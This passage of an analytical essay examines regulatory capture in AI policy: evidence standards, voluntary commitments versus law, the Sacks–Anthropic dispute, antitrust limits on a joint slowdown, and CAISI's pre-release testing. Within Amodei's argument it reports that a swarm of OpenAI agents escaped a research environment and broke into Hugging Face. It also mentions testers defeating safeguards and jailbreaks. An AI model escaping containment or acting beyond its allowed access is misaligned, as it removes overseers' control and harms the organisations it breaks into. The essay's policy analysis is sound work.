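A private admission of motive can also mislead. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the abolition of the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator. He wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while the supervision was "almost entirely nominal", and he predicted that the commission would come to share the railroads' view as it grew older. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof of capture. Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only what one interested lawyer expected, not what the commissioners later did. A leaked memo in which an AI company called government testing a useful formality would deserve attention, but it would have the same limitation.

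Very few cases meet the whole standard. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which admitted no new major airlines, probably comes closest in the United States, but even there they find the industry's role hard to prove.

### Four channels of influence

Lobbying and donations are the most familiar means of capture. A company may reward a politician who helps it, or threaten an agency with lawsuits or opposition from the company's political allies. Public records of donations and lobbying show who spent money, but not what the money achieved, because donors often support politicians who already agree with them. A change of position is better evidence, particularly if an official abandoned a rule soon after a company objected and no new facts had emerged. Successive drafts, meeting diaries and letters can reveal this sequence.

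Jobs can also lead to capture. An official who hopes to work for a company may avoid offending it, and an official who used to work there may still share its views. Carpenter and Moss mention a telecommunications commissioner who cast pivotal votes in a series of industry-friendly decisions and left just over a year later for a senior post at a regulated company. They consider capture plausible in that case but not proven. The evidence would be stronger if it showed that job talks began before the votes, or that officials who later joined the industry had been more lenient than colleagues who handled similar cases and stayed.

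Banning such moves also has drawbacks. De Chiara and Schwarz mathematically modelled officials who may later work for the companies they inspect. In their model, the prospect of a job lets a company signal that it will reward leniency, but a complete ban usually works less well than a rule that makes the job depend on what the official reported about the company. A complete ban would be especially harmful to an AI testing centre, since many of the people who understand frontier models work for the companies that build them.

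Capture through control of information is harder to see. Wendy Wagner's *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010) describes how it works when American agencies write rules. The law requires an agency to consider every comment it receives but doesn't limit how much anyone may send. A company with enough lawyers and engineers can keep up a stream of letters, technical memoranda, petitions and appeals. Groups with less money cannot read it all, let alone answer it, and gradually drop out. Officials then hear mostly from the industry, even if they are determined to resist its pressure.

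To detect this, a researcher could check who took part at each stage of a decision, who dropped out as the material became more technical, and whether the agency could independently verify the companies' figures. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined 2,664 public comments on AI and found little sign that comments alone work this way, since businesses offered less evidence than other groups in comments of equal length. Pre-release testing carries a different risk because it takes place in private. Outside groups take no part, so a researcher cannot look for them dropping out, and a developer can shape what officials know by withholding information as well as by flooding them with it.

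The last channel is a shared outlook, which the legal scholar James Kwak calls cultural capture. As Moss and Carpenter summarise his argument, officials become so persuaded by an industry's worldview that they believe they serve the public by advancing the industry's agenda. Engstrom (2013) contrasts this "creeping colonization of ideas" with the older picture, in which well-organised interests win because they have more at stake. The economist Luigi Zingales extends the concern to academic experts, whose advice could bring an industry's views into an agency even if every official is honest.

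Since such officials are sincere, an investigator will find no bribe and perhaps no suspicious letter. One way to look for cultural capture is to give the same evidence to agency staff and to equally qualified people with no ties to the industry, and compare their conclusions. If the two groups disagree, the agency may still be right, because its staff may have learned something from working with companies, but the disagreement would show which assumptions need an outside check. The investigator could also ask the officials for the best argument against the industry's position and for the facts that would change their minds.

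Shutting out industry views altogether would also do harm. In *Regulatory Capture and Quality*, Tai uses a formal model that assumes an industry can shift an official's preferences, and that some of its efforts to do so also produce useful information. Under these assumptions, the hope of winning the official over gives the industry a reason to supply more of that information, which can improve the rules.

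### Is the test too loose or too strict?

People rarely agree on what the public interest is, so a critic who decides afterwards what the public needed can call any rule captured. Wallach's *What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review of Carpenter and Moss's book, described capture as "a rather undisciplined political idea". In the AI debate, Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that new laws aimed at AI would tend to entrench large companies, and that firms such as Google and Facebook would probably shape the rules meant to constrain them. People who want strict laws can make the same accusation when a legislature leaves those companies alone, and if both regulation and its absence count as capture, the word means little more than disapproval.

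Carpenter and Moss ask only that a critic state a measure of the public interest and defend it. They mention two possible measures, the repeated choices of democratic majorities and an economic cost-benefit analysis, but do not choose between them. One critic might say that no developer should release a model that gives substantial help to someone building a biological weapon, whatever harm the delay causes. Another might put more weight on getting new medical tools to patients quickly. They could reach opposite verdicts on the same testing policy, but because both have stated their measures, each could check the other's facts and challenge the other's reasoning. A finding of capture therefore always depends on a stated view of the public interest, a limitation it shares with most judgements about public policy.

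Requiring proof of intent may be too strict. A shared outlook can develop without anybody planning it, and Wagner says that information capture can happen even when no company is trying to manipulate the agency. The public loses just as much in such cases, but Carpenter and Moss would not count them as capture unless companies set out to change officials' thinking for their own benefit. They admit that their standard may miss some real cases, but they believe that false accusations are far more common.

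Their answer is persuasive as a rule for making accusations, because saying that a company captured an agency accuses the company of wrongdoing, and an accuser should have evidence. It is much less persuasive as a guide to designing institutions, because a government should want to correct a bias towards industry whether or not anyone intended it. It is best to reserve the word "capture" for cases that pass all three steps, and to correct unintended bias without waiting for proof of blame.

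### Five questions to ask of any arrangement

Fully proving capture may depend on documents that stay secret for years. Outsiders can often answer five simpler questions much sooner. The answers cannot prove capture, but they show where capture would be easy and what to investigate.

- **Who sets the terms?** Somebody decides which dangers a test covers, which version of the model the testers receive and how long they have. If the developer decides all of this alone, it can steer the test away from its weak points.
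- **Who sees the results?** If only the company and the agency see them, nobody else can tell a thorough test from a shallow one, or learn that both ignored a warning.
- **Who can say no?** An agency that cannot delay a release or impose a penalty depends on the company's goodwill. If the company is the one that cannot refuse, the danger may be state control instead.
- **Who else is heard?** Independent scientists, smaller companies and public-interest groups can challenge claims that officials and large developers both take for granted, provided that they have the time, money and access to do so.
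- **Who gains?** The comparison should include the public, the largest developers, their smaller rivals and the officials themselves. A large gain for one company is a reason to look for evidence that it caused the decision, since a good rule can also happen to suit it.

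## What are the arguments for and against cooperation?

Cooperation can help or harm the public, depending on what would happen without it. Even a weak agreement with government testers is an improvement if a company would otherwise test its models alone, but it may leave people with less protection if a legislature would otherwise pass an enforceable law. Supporters tend to compare cooperation with no outside scrutiny, while critics compare it with a law, so much of their disagreement is about which alternative is realistic.

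### What the public can gain

Officials who work with developers learn things they could not find out from outside. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators the kind of access an employee has. The evaluators would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. He pointed to banking, where supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. An evaluator inside the company may hear that engineers skipped a test, which nobody could discover from the finished model. But these evaluators would come from private organisations such as METR, a non-profit that studies dangerous abilities in AI models, so the government would learn only what they were free to tell it.

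Early access also lets testers find faults before anybody exploits them, as they did with early versions of Anthropic's classifiers. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, doubts that the main check should come when a model is released. In Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), she argued that companies have such strong commercial reasons to launch quickly that any pre-release test could easily be rushed. A model can also do harm before its release, if employees misuse it or it leaks to an adversary. Toner would have assessors examine each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter. Amodei's resident evaluators would largely address her objection, which is about the timing of cooperation.

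Cooperation is also faster than legislation. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. He wrote that in four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Over most of that time, Congress passed no general law on frontier models, while CAISI signed its first testing agreements and then renegotiated them.

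The legal scholar Gregory Dickinson gives a reason to distrust this speed. He argues that when agencies find formal rule-making too slow, they turn to guidance documents and informal enforcement, which are less open and harder for voters to control. He would leave most of the work to courts applying old, general laws on fraud, contracts and injury. His warning matters most for political choices, such as how much danger people should accept in return for a useful model, and a quick private agreement is a poor way to make those. It has less force for urgent technical work, such as fixing a software flaw within a week, where a public consultation would benefit nobody.

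Officials who test real models also become better at judging them, and their ignorance can harm everyone. In June 2026, the US government imposed export restrictions after Amazon warned about a jailbreak, and the restrictions led Anthropic to switch off two models for all its customers. Industry and government had not agreed on how serious a jailbreak must be to justify alarm. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) cites one person familiar with the events, who said the government might not have imposed the restrictions if the two sides had agreed on a scale. A single anonymous source cannot establish that, but a common scale could plausibly have helped officials choose a milder response.

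Building government expertise through cooperation has a drawback, because staff whose work depends on companies' consent have a reason to stay on good terms with them. The economist Thomas Lyon noted in "Green Firms Bearing Gifts" (*Regulation*, 2003) that voluntary environmental schemes secure a continuing role for the agency staff who run them, with tasks such as collecting data and spreading technical information. A government can reduce this problem by paying for its own computers and experts, so that its testers remain useful even if a developer stops cooperating.

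### Borrowed credibility and closed doors

A company that works with a government looks more trustworthy, whether or not it has become safer. The chemical industry understood this after a toxic leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in the 1980s. A survey found that Americans trusted chemical companies about as little as tobacco companies. The industry's American trade association responded with Responsible Care, a programme of voluntary commitments on health, safety and the environment. Lyon quotes a former president of the association who called it "the industry's franchise to operate".

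Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) under Biden, thinks AI companies are repeating the pattern. After six of them signed the White House accord of September 2026, she called self-regulation by large technology companies "a proven failure", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). Trump called the accord only "morally binding". It provides for audits, but the law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out that it has no formal enforcement mechanism.

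A company may even prefer weak law because its own good behaviour stands out more under it. In a model by the economists de Bettignies and Robinson, some employees value the chance to correct social ills, and their employer captures part of that value. In some settings the company does best by lobbying for bad rules and profiting as a "good citizen" under them. Voluntary responsibility can therefore leave society better or worse off, depending on how much it costs to influence politicians.

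In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) draws a more hopeful conclusion from a similar observation about employees. He says many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then take more interest in the practice. This "race to the top", as he calls it, may well spread practices that recruits can see and admire, but it does much less for those that only an inspector would notice. The public would do better to give companies credit based on published results.

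Cooperation can also hide decisions from the public. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, compared AI executives to priests who speak Latin to keep everyone else from understanding, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic shared a draft federal AI safety bill with a few congressional offices, and the public learned of it only because someone gave a version to the press. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal lobbying, replied that policymakers had naturally wanted to see the company's ideas as a bill.

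Some secrecy is justified. Publishing a flaw before the company has repaired it would help attackers, and testers may rely on classified knowledge. These reasons justify withholding technical details, often only for a few weeks, but not the terms of an agreement, the number of tests, or the text of a proposed law.

Companies that cooperate may gain an advantage over those that don't. Fortune (2026) described a long-standing fear of "industrial capture", in which a handful of companies develop powerful AI while working closely with governments, and everyone's safety depends on the rivalries of the people in charge. In 2023 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio called control of AI by a few companies the "number two problem", after threats to human survival. Officials who want to test frontier models have to meet the few companies that own them, but they don't have to let those companies alone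 decide the rules for everyone else.

### When a voluntary measure replaces a law

Critics say that cooperation crowds out law by making it less likely to pass. In a hypothetical case, a proposed law would cost a company 500 and has a 60% chance of passing, so the company's expected loss is 300. If adopting a voluntary measure persuaded enough legislators to cut that chance to 20%, the expected loss would fall to 100. The company would therefore benefit from adopting the measure if it cost less than 200.

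The law would be worth 1,000 to the public and the voluntary measure 300. Without the measure, the law has a 60% chance of passing, for an expected value of 600. With the measure, that chance falls to 20%. The expected value is then 440, of which 200 comes from the chance of getting the law and 240 from the 80% chance of having only the measure.

| | Without the measure | With the measure |
|---|---|---|
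| Chance that the law passes | 60% | 20% |
| Company's expected loss from the law | 300 | 100 |
| Public's expected benefit | 600 | 440 |

The company has done something useful, but the public is still worse off by 160. The calculation assumes that the measure adds nothing once the law has passed, so its value counts only in the 80% of cases where the law fails. The measure would have to be worth more than 500 to leave the public better off, because 80% of 500 is the 400 that the public loses from the law's smaller chance of passing. In general, if that chance falls from *p* to *q*, the measure must be worth more than (*p* − *q*) ÷ (1 − *q*) of the law's value.

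The result is very different if the law was unlikely anyway. If adopting a measure would lower the law's chance of passing only from 10% to 5%, the public gains from any measure worth more than about 53. But the company now saves only 25 by adopting one, so it has little reason to offer anything expensive. Companies therefore have the least reason to offer much when they think a law is unlikely, which is also when cooperation is least likely to displace one.

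The economists who worked out the theory were more optimistic. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) took account of what it costs citizens to fight for a law. In their model, companies voluntarily do enough that the fight is no longer worthwhile. In the example, if citizens' groups would have to spend more than 160 to keep the law's chance at 60%, they do better to accept the voluntary measure. The paper shows that, under certain conditions, this outcome leaves somebody better off and nobody worse off. It also found that American companies cut their toxic releases more where membership of conservation groups had grown, which suggests that the threat of regulation was producing the voluntary action.

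Lyon later concluded that the public is unlikely to suffer from an industry's self-regulation, because dissatisfied citizens can still use the resources they saved to campaign for a law. This holds only if citizens can tell that the industry's measures are inadequate. People living near a chemical plant can read figures for its emissions, but nobody outside an AI company can easily tell how much its safety programme is worth. This information asymmetry is the best reason for cooperating, but it also weakens the best defence of voluntary measures.

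Lyon was harsher about voluntary schemes run by governments, arguing that companies have more reason to fight a bill if they expect such a scheme to follow its defeat. He gave the example of the Clinton administration, which proposed energy taxes in early 1993, met fierce resistance and dropped the proposal by June. Its climate plan later that year relied on subsidies and voluntary programmes.

The evidence from AI is mixed. Baker Botts reported that the Trump administration has repeatedly rejected sweeping legislation in favour of what the president called "tremendous self-policing". Critics can fairly say that the accord gives him something to offer instead of a law. However, he already opposed such a law and could veto one, so the accord probably did little to make one less likely while he is president.

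Voluntary disclosure by AI companies did not prevent California from passing a disclosure law. By June 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all had policies of publishing how they tested their models. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports that Amodei still argued for a national law, because companies might become less willing to disclose as their models grew more powerful. That autumn, California required the largest developers to publish their safety protocols, a duty the companies' example had shown to be feasible.

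Critics charged that Anthropic's draft bill would replace strict state laws with a mild national one. Cimino said that Congress should override state laws only in return for a very strong federal standard, and promised to make the states' remaining role clearer. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz answered in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the draft contained no such standard. Anyone can test the charge by comparing the duties in the final text with those in the state laws it would cancel. The best evidence for a similar charge against voluntary agreements would come from legislators who dropped a bill they had supported and cited the agreement as their reason.

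### Raising rivals' costs

A company can profit from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described this in 1983 as "raising rivals' costs". For example, a rule might add $1 per customer to a leading company's costs and $3 to its rival's. If the rival raises its price by $3, the leader can raise its own by $2. The leader then earns $1 more from each customer, and its price has fallen by $1 relative to its rival's.

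Bruce Yandle, another economist, explained in the same year why unlikely allies support such rules. In the American South, Baptists wanted to ban the sale of alcohol on Sundays for moral reasons. Bootleggers wanted the same ban because they made money selling alcohol illegally while the legal shops were closed. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass the law. Lyon describes a similar alliance in the late 1970s, when environmentalists and the producers of dirty eastern coal helped bring about a rule requiring every new coal-fired power station to clean its smoke, whatever coal it burned. Western producers, whose coal was already cleaner, lost much of their advantage.

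A rule can still be good when a company that backs it stands to gain. DuPont was the world's leading producer of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators that damage the ozone layer. In 1988, after new evidence of the damage, it volunteered to stop making them by 1999. Two years later, governments tightened an international treaty to phase out CFCs by 2000. DuPont gained more than any other company because it was well ahead in making substitutes, but Lyon thinks the benefit to the environment probably outweighed any loss of competition. DuPont's offer had also shown regulators, more convincingly than lobbying would have, that a ban was affordable.

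In AI, the likeliest way to burden small rivals is a fixed cost, one that is the same for every company. If an audit and the staff to prepare for it cost $10 million a year, the burden looks like this:

| Company's annual revenue | Cost with no exemption | Cost if companies below $500 million are exempt |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million | 20% of revenue | nothing |
| $500 million | 2% | 2% |
| $40 billion | 0.025% | 0.025% |

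Without an exemption, the smallest company pays 800 times as large a share of its revenue as the biggest company does. It might have to give up, while the biggest would hardly be affected. A $500 million threshold, like those in some state laws, exempts the smallest company entirely.

A company with rich investors and few customers could train a dangerous model and stay exempt under a revenue threshold, so some proposals count spending on training instead. A threshold also doesn't help a competitor just above it, which pays 80 times the share that the giant pays.

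### The accusation against Anthropic

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's chief adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Nextgov's *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies* (2025) reported. He was replying to a social media post in which Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called AI a "real and mysterious creature". Clark found the accusation "perplexing", according to The Decoder.

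A week later, Amodei (2025), in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, pointed to the California law that Anthropic had just supported, which exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million. He said Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption, and that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers.

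This is a strong answer to the claim that the law would crush start-ups, but it does not cover rivals of Anthropic's own size. Some of them had less experience publishing safety plans and may have found the law more of a nuisance, though writing and publishing a safety protocol costs them very little compared with training a model. Sacks would have a much stronger case if drafts or letters showed Anthropic asking for a lower threshold, or for duties that it already met and its competitors would struggle to meet. His case would be much weaker if the legislature's records confirmed that Anthropic had proposed the exemption.

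Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026, after Amodei responded to an investor's criticism of Anthropic by writing that the company tried to design rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller ones. Sacks warned against a "DMV for AI", referring to the American driving-licence office known for its queues, and predicted that models would wait for approval while China moved ahead. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, conceded that large companies find compliance easier, but compared AI with restaurants. San Francisco inspects its restaurants and still has more than 3,000 of them. The comparison shows that safety rules and competition can coexist, though opening a restaurant takes far less money than starting a frontier developer.

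Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman under Trump, whose agency was by then investigating several AI companies, also warned of a "moat" that would protect established companies from competition. In August 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026), he called competition between model developers "pretty ferocious", pointed to new models almost every week, and said that the cost of building a competitive one seemed to be falling. He worried more about monopolies in chips, energy and construction. His description of the market gives a starting point for testing his warning, which will look sound if new developers stop appearing after a safety law passes even though training costs are still falling, but not if they keep arriving.

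### A joint slowdown or a cartel?

Amodei greatly intensified the dispute in a September 2026 essay by asking competitors to slow down together. His reasons were that AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their successors, and that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had escaped from a research environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He feared that such a swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He thought an extra year or two of safety research before models became critically powerful would greatly reduce the danger.

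His plan has three steps. First, developers would admit resident evaluators, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on how fast they advance without checks. Finally, democratic governments would seek an understanding with authoritarian ones. The plan would not stop training altogether. Sam Altman of OpenAI backed it and promised to admit evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

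The second part runs into antitrust law, which forbids competitors to restrict trade by agreement. Felstead (2026) explains in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that American courts judge most such agreements by weighing their benefits to competition against their harms. The courts condemn a few kinds, notably promises to limit output, without hearing any justification. A joint pause is, on its face, a promise by competitors not to make or sell something.

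Arguing that the pause is for safety may not help. An American engineers' society once banned its members from bidding against one another on price, arguing that competition would lead to dangerous work. The Supreme Court rejected that argument as an attack on the basic policy of antitrust law. A judge might treat AI differently because a catastrophe would hurt people who had never bought the product. But a company would still risk years of litigation and damages of three times the loss.

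The legal risk depends on how companies design the pause. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement to challenge, but others may continue development. A formal agreement with inspections and penalties would hold much better, but it is the most exposed to legal challenge because those features also help a prosecutor prove that an agreement exists. Felstead thinks separate contracts between each company and the same auditor, who tests models and triggers pauses, would be easier to defend, though even this might look like a joint restriction.

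Amodei asked the government for a "narrow waiver" of antitrust law to allow certain conversations about safety. Sacks told the companies to stop pretending that they needed the law suspended "so you can form a cartel", as quoted in The Patriot Post's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026). Ferguson, giving his personal opinion, said that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that seek regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. Aidan Gomez, a founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a small group of companies with shared commercial interests should not write the rules while protected by a waiver. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* also reported that antitrust experts objected that existing law already leaves room for cooperation against catastrophic risks. Chris Lehane of OpenAI saw no need for a waiver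 just to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google.

Ferguson was right to consider the two requests together. A slowdown alone could save the leading companies a lot of money, but it would also give their competitors time to catch up, and a cartel that cannot keep newcomers out rarely lasts. If new regulations also held back the companies behind them, the leaders could slow down and keep their lead. The main question is therefore whether the limits apply only to developers at the frontier, as Amodei says his proposals generally do, or also to those trying to reach it.

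The cartel charge would be stronger if the companies' talks covered prices, customers or launch dates unrelated to danger, or if they chose and paid an evaluator who reported only to them. Sacks already disputes METR's independence and says it has close ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Published danger levels, a judge from outside the industry and a fixed end date would all count against the charge. Felstead prefers a statute that orders developers to stop at specified danger levels, since companies that obey the law are not conspiring. Such a statute would answer the cartel objection, but it is the kind of regulation that Sacks and Ferguson distrust.

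The Patriot Post's column, which its author says Anthropic's Claude wrote almost entirely, makes the good point that a large company can easily absorb the fixed cost of an audit. Liability, by contrast, grows with the harm a product does, so it would fall hardest on the companies with the most users. The column criticized Amodei's essay for ignoring liability, and Khanna, a critic of the industry, demanded both liability and criminal penalties. Anthropic's support for a strict liability law would therefore be good evidence against the capture charge. Cimino said that the company's draft bill left the states' common law on liability in place, which is a small step toward such support.

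In November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and safety. Anthropic had told investors it would slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort, so the delay went a little further than that. A delay that costs a company sales is better evidence of sincerity than an essay, though outsiders cannot check how much of the delay Anthropic would have needed anyway. The sacrifice could still be self-interested, since DuPont also gave up a product before its competitors had to.

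Amodei now wants a law, too. His proposals include a government power to block unsafe models and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a powerful new model to build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Representative Greg Casar replied that Congress should ban AI too powerful for humans to control, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to do so. To supporters of a ban, Amodei's milder law may look like another substitute. He presents it as a minimum and opposes broad preemption of state laws, as Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi) noted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. If Anthropic's lobbyists accept a bill that stops states from going further, it will be hard to believe that he means his law as a minimum.

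### OpenAI's call for national rules

On 9 September 2026, a few days before Amodei's essay, OpenAI said voluntary commitments were no longer enough. Lehane asked Congress to require common testing standards, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and incident reports for the most advanced systems, and to act before it adjourned in December. OpenAI promised to keep supporting state laws until Congress acted, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*.

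NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* described OpenAI's support for regulation as a reversal. The company endorsed four California bills, including some it had lobbied against. It said it had changed its mind because of a recent jump in AI's abilities. Accidents involving its own agents had also made it much harder for OpenAI to argue that it could regulate itself.

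Critics close to the White House replied that such rules would protect the leading companies and raise costs for smaller ones. OpenAI had tried to answer this objection in advance by proposing that the rules cover only the handful of companies with the most powerful models and exempt open models. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reglas federales obligatorias para la seguridad de la IA avanzada* (2026), a Spanish-language report, OpenAI would also exempt start-ups, small developers and researchers, and it regards voluntary standards as an addition to government oversight, not a replacement for it.

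The proposal could still hurt small companies, because Lehane wants a developer's duties to depend on what its models can do, not on its size. If the cost of building a capable model is falling, as Ferguson thinks, a company with revenue of $50 million might one day build one that triggers these duties and face the 20% burden. Exempting the company because it is small would leave a dangerous model unchecked. Congress could avoid both problems by paying for the tests itself or by charging developers in proportion to their revenue. OpenAI's reaction to either idea would be some evidence of its motives, because a company that hoped to burden its rivals would have a reason to resist.

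OpenAI has so far supported principles, which requires little of it, and has not named a federal bill. One of the California bills it backed, SB 813, sets up a way to approve independent evaluators but does not require any developer to hire one, as Diario TI pointed out. The charge of capture would be stronger if OpenAI's lobbyists pressed for an expensive licence, a requirement to use assessors the company had helped choose, or an end to state laws in return for weaker federal ones. It would be weaker if OpenAI supported a bill that put most of the cost on the largest developers, and kept supporting it after Congress added audits or penalties the company had not requested.

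## What happens when a government tests a model before release?

The public gains more from cooperation when government tests find real dangers and companies act on them. The United States has two voluntary testing schemes. CAISI's agreements with individual developers go back to 2024, and President Trump's executive order of June 2026 added a scheme for models with advanced hacking abilities. In Britain, UK AISI does the testing. Officials cannot block a release under any of these schemes.

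### The agreement

CAISI's agreements of 5 May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI let the government evaluate models before and after release and carry out related research. CAISI also renegotiated its older agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match its instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. According to NIST, the terms are flexible enough for officials to respond quickly to advances in AI.

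NIST's announcement does not specify how early a company must hand over a model, how long the testers may keep it, or what happens if the two sides disagree about a danger. A company that delivered a model three days before launch would have given access before release, but the testers would have time for little more than automated checks. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (US Congressional Research Service, 2026) points out that the original agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic also did not provide for public transparency about testing or cover every frontier developer. The agreements of May 2026 added three more companies, but the testing became less transparent soon afterwards.

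### The version that testers receive

Developers often remove some or all of the safeguards from a model before giving it to CAISI, and testers can compare the results with those of the customer version. Suppose the model completes 60 out of 100 hacking exercises without safeguards, while the customer version completes 3. Testers can use the first result to judge the danger if somebody steals the weights or gets past the safeguards, and the second to judge how well the safeguards stood up to the methods they tried.

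Even with access like this, which UK AISI also had when it tested OpenAI's products in 2025, testers have to trust the developer. They cannot easily tell whether the model they received is the company's strongest, or whether it will change before launch, since developers often keep training and adjusting a model until shortly before release. CAISI's right to assess models after release helps, because testers can repeat their exercises on the public version and look for unexplained differences.

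### Testers from several agencies

Officials from across the government may join CAISI's evaluations, and they give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of specialists from several agencies that CAISI convenes to study AI and national security. An expert on nerve agents, for instance, can judge whether a model's answer would help an attacker, which a software engineer usually cannot. If an answer involves secret information, the agreements allow the testers to work in classified settings.

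Handing models to the government creates its own security risk. The Congressional Research Service warned that federal systems holding both sensitive model details and cyber threat data could become a target for malicious actors. A company that protects its weights well may therefore hesitate to give them to an agency with weaker defences.

### Which dangers they look for

American testers concentrate on national security. When the Commerce Department announced the May agreements, officials wanted to identify threats "ranging from cyberattacks to military misuse", according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. The agreements are also meant to help the government understand international competition in AI.

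The centre's early plans were broader. Serena Oduro of Data & Society, a research institute, attended NIST's first public workshop on the subject in November 2023. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America’s Most Vulnerable* (2025), she recalls that NIST proposed a working group on society and technology, which later became a group on safety and security. She had asked for all the groups to address concerns such as bias and discrimination, but NIST did not adopt the suggestion.

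She also notes that CAISI was told in 2025 to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. If CAISI found a serious fault in an American model, European regulators could cite the finding to support the rules that CAISI is supposed to resist. This gives CAISI a reason to keep such findings quiet, even if no company asks it to.

### How a test measures danger

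Many tests begin with a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks used to compare models. In autumn 2026 Scale AI, a company that builds tests for businesses and governments, released a chemistry benchmark called DualChem, the first from its partnership with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that experts chose 600 questions on subjects such as designing and making molecules, and that reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Earlier benchmarks mostly contained openly harmful requests, while DualChem's questions are realistic ones whose answers could be used for good or harm, since the same process may produce a medicine or a poison.

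Scale tested about 30 frontier models on the questions. They answered roughly 50% correctly overall, and the best reached about 67%. More worryingly, and contrary to the researchers' expectations, the models showed no pattern of refusing more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit. Even when a model recognised that a question could have a dangerous use, it usually answered anyway.

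These figures suggest that developers have not taught their models to weigh risk against benefit as experts do, a problem a company can work on. They do not measure how many people could make a chemical weapon with a model's help. A correct answer to one question falls far short of a working laboratory process, and a model that answers an ambiguous question may be helping an honest chemist.

A government can build its tests with a private company. Scale and CAISI signed a research agreement in February 2025, and Scale says the government chose chemistry as the subject. Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, said that governments should interpret the results and make the policy decisions. That division of labour is sensible, but Scale still has commercial interests. It sells testing to the private sector, so it has a reason not to offend developers. It would also like the government to buy more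 tests, so it has a reason to make the dangers look serious. These opposing incentives may not cancel out.

Outsiders cannot easily check the balance because Scale does not share the questions widely. This is reasonable because models can learn the answers to a public test and then score well without being any safer. CAISI could partly solve the problem by letting a few independent chemists review the questions in confidence and publish their opinions.

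Benchmarks work less well for AI agents. In AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gave the example of an agent that books a flight. The agent would pass a test that checks only the booking, even if it had made a huge mistake along the way. Testers have to read the whole record of what the agent did, which takes far more work, and Kapoor said there was still no standard process for testing how safely agents behave in the real world.

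### What the company hears and what it must do

After a test, officials can tell the developer what they found, and the developer decides how to respond. NIST describes the intended result as "voluntary product improvements". In its announcement, NIST does not mention any duty to fix a fault, repeat a test or postpone a launch.

Companies have nevertheless made changes. OpenAI fixed the flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent, and Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards after government testers defeated them. Both accounts come from the companies themselves, and a company is more likely to talk about faults it has fixed than warnings it has rejected. The cases show that government testers can find serious problems that skilled developers missed, but not how often this happens.

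CAISI reports completing more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month between the first agreements and May 2026. At its present budget of $10 million a year, it could have spent at most around $400,000 on each, even if it had done nothing else. The total could include both thorough examinations lasting weeks and short automated runs. A more useful record would show how many serious faults the evaluations found, what share of them companies fixed before release, and how many launches were delayed. CAISI could publish those totals without revealing any methods of attack.

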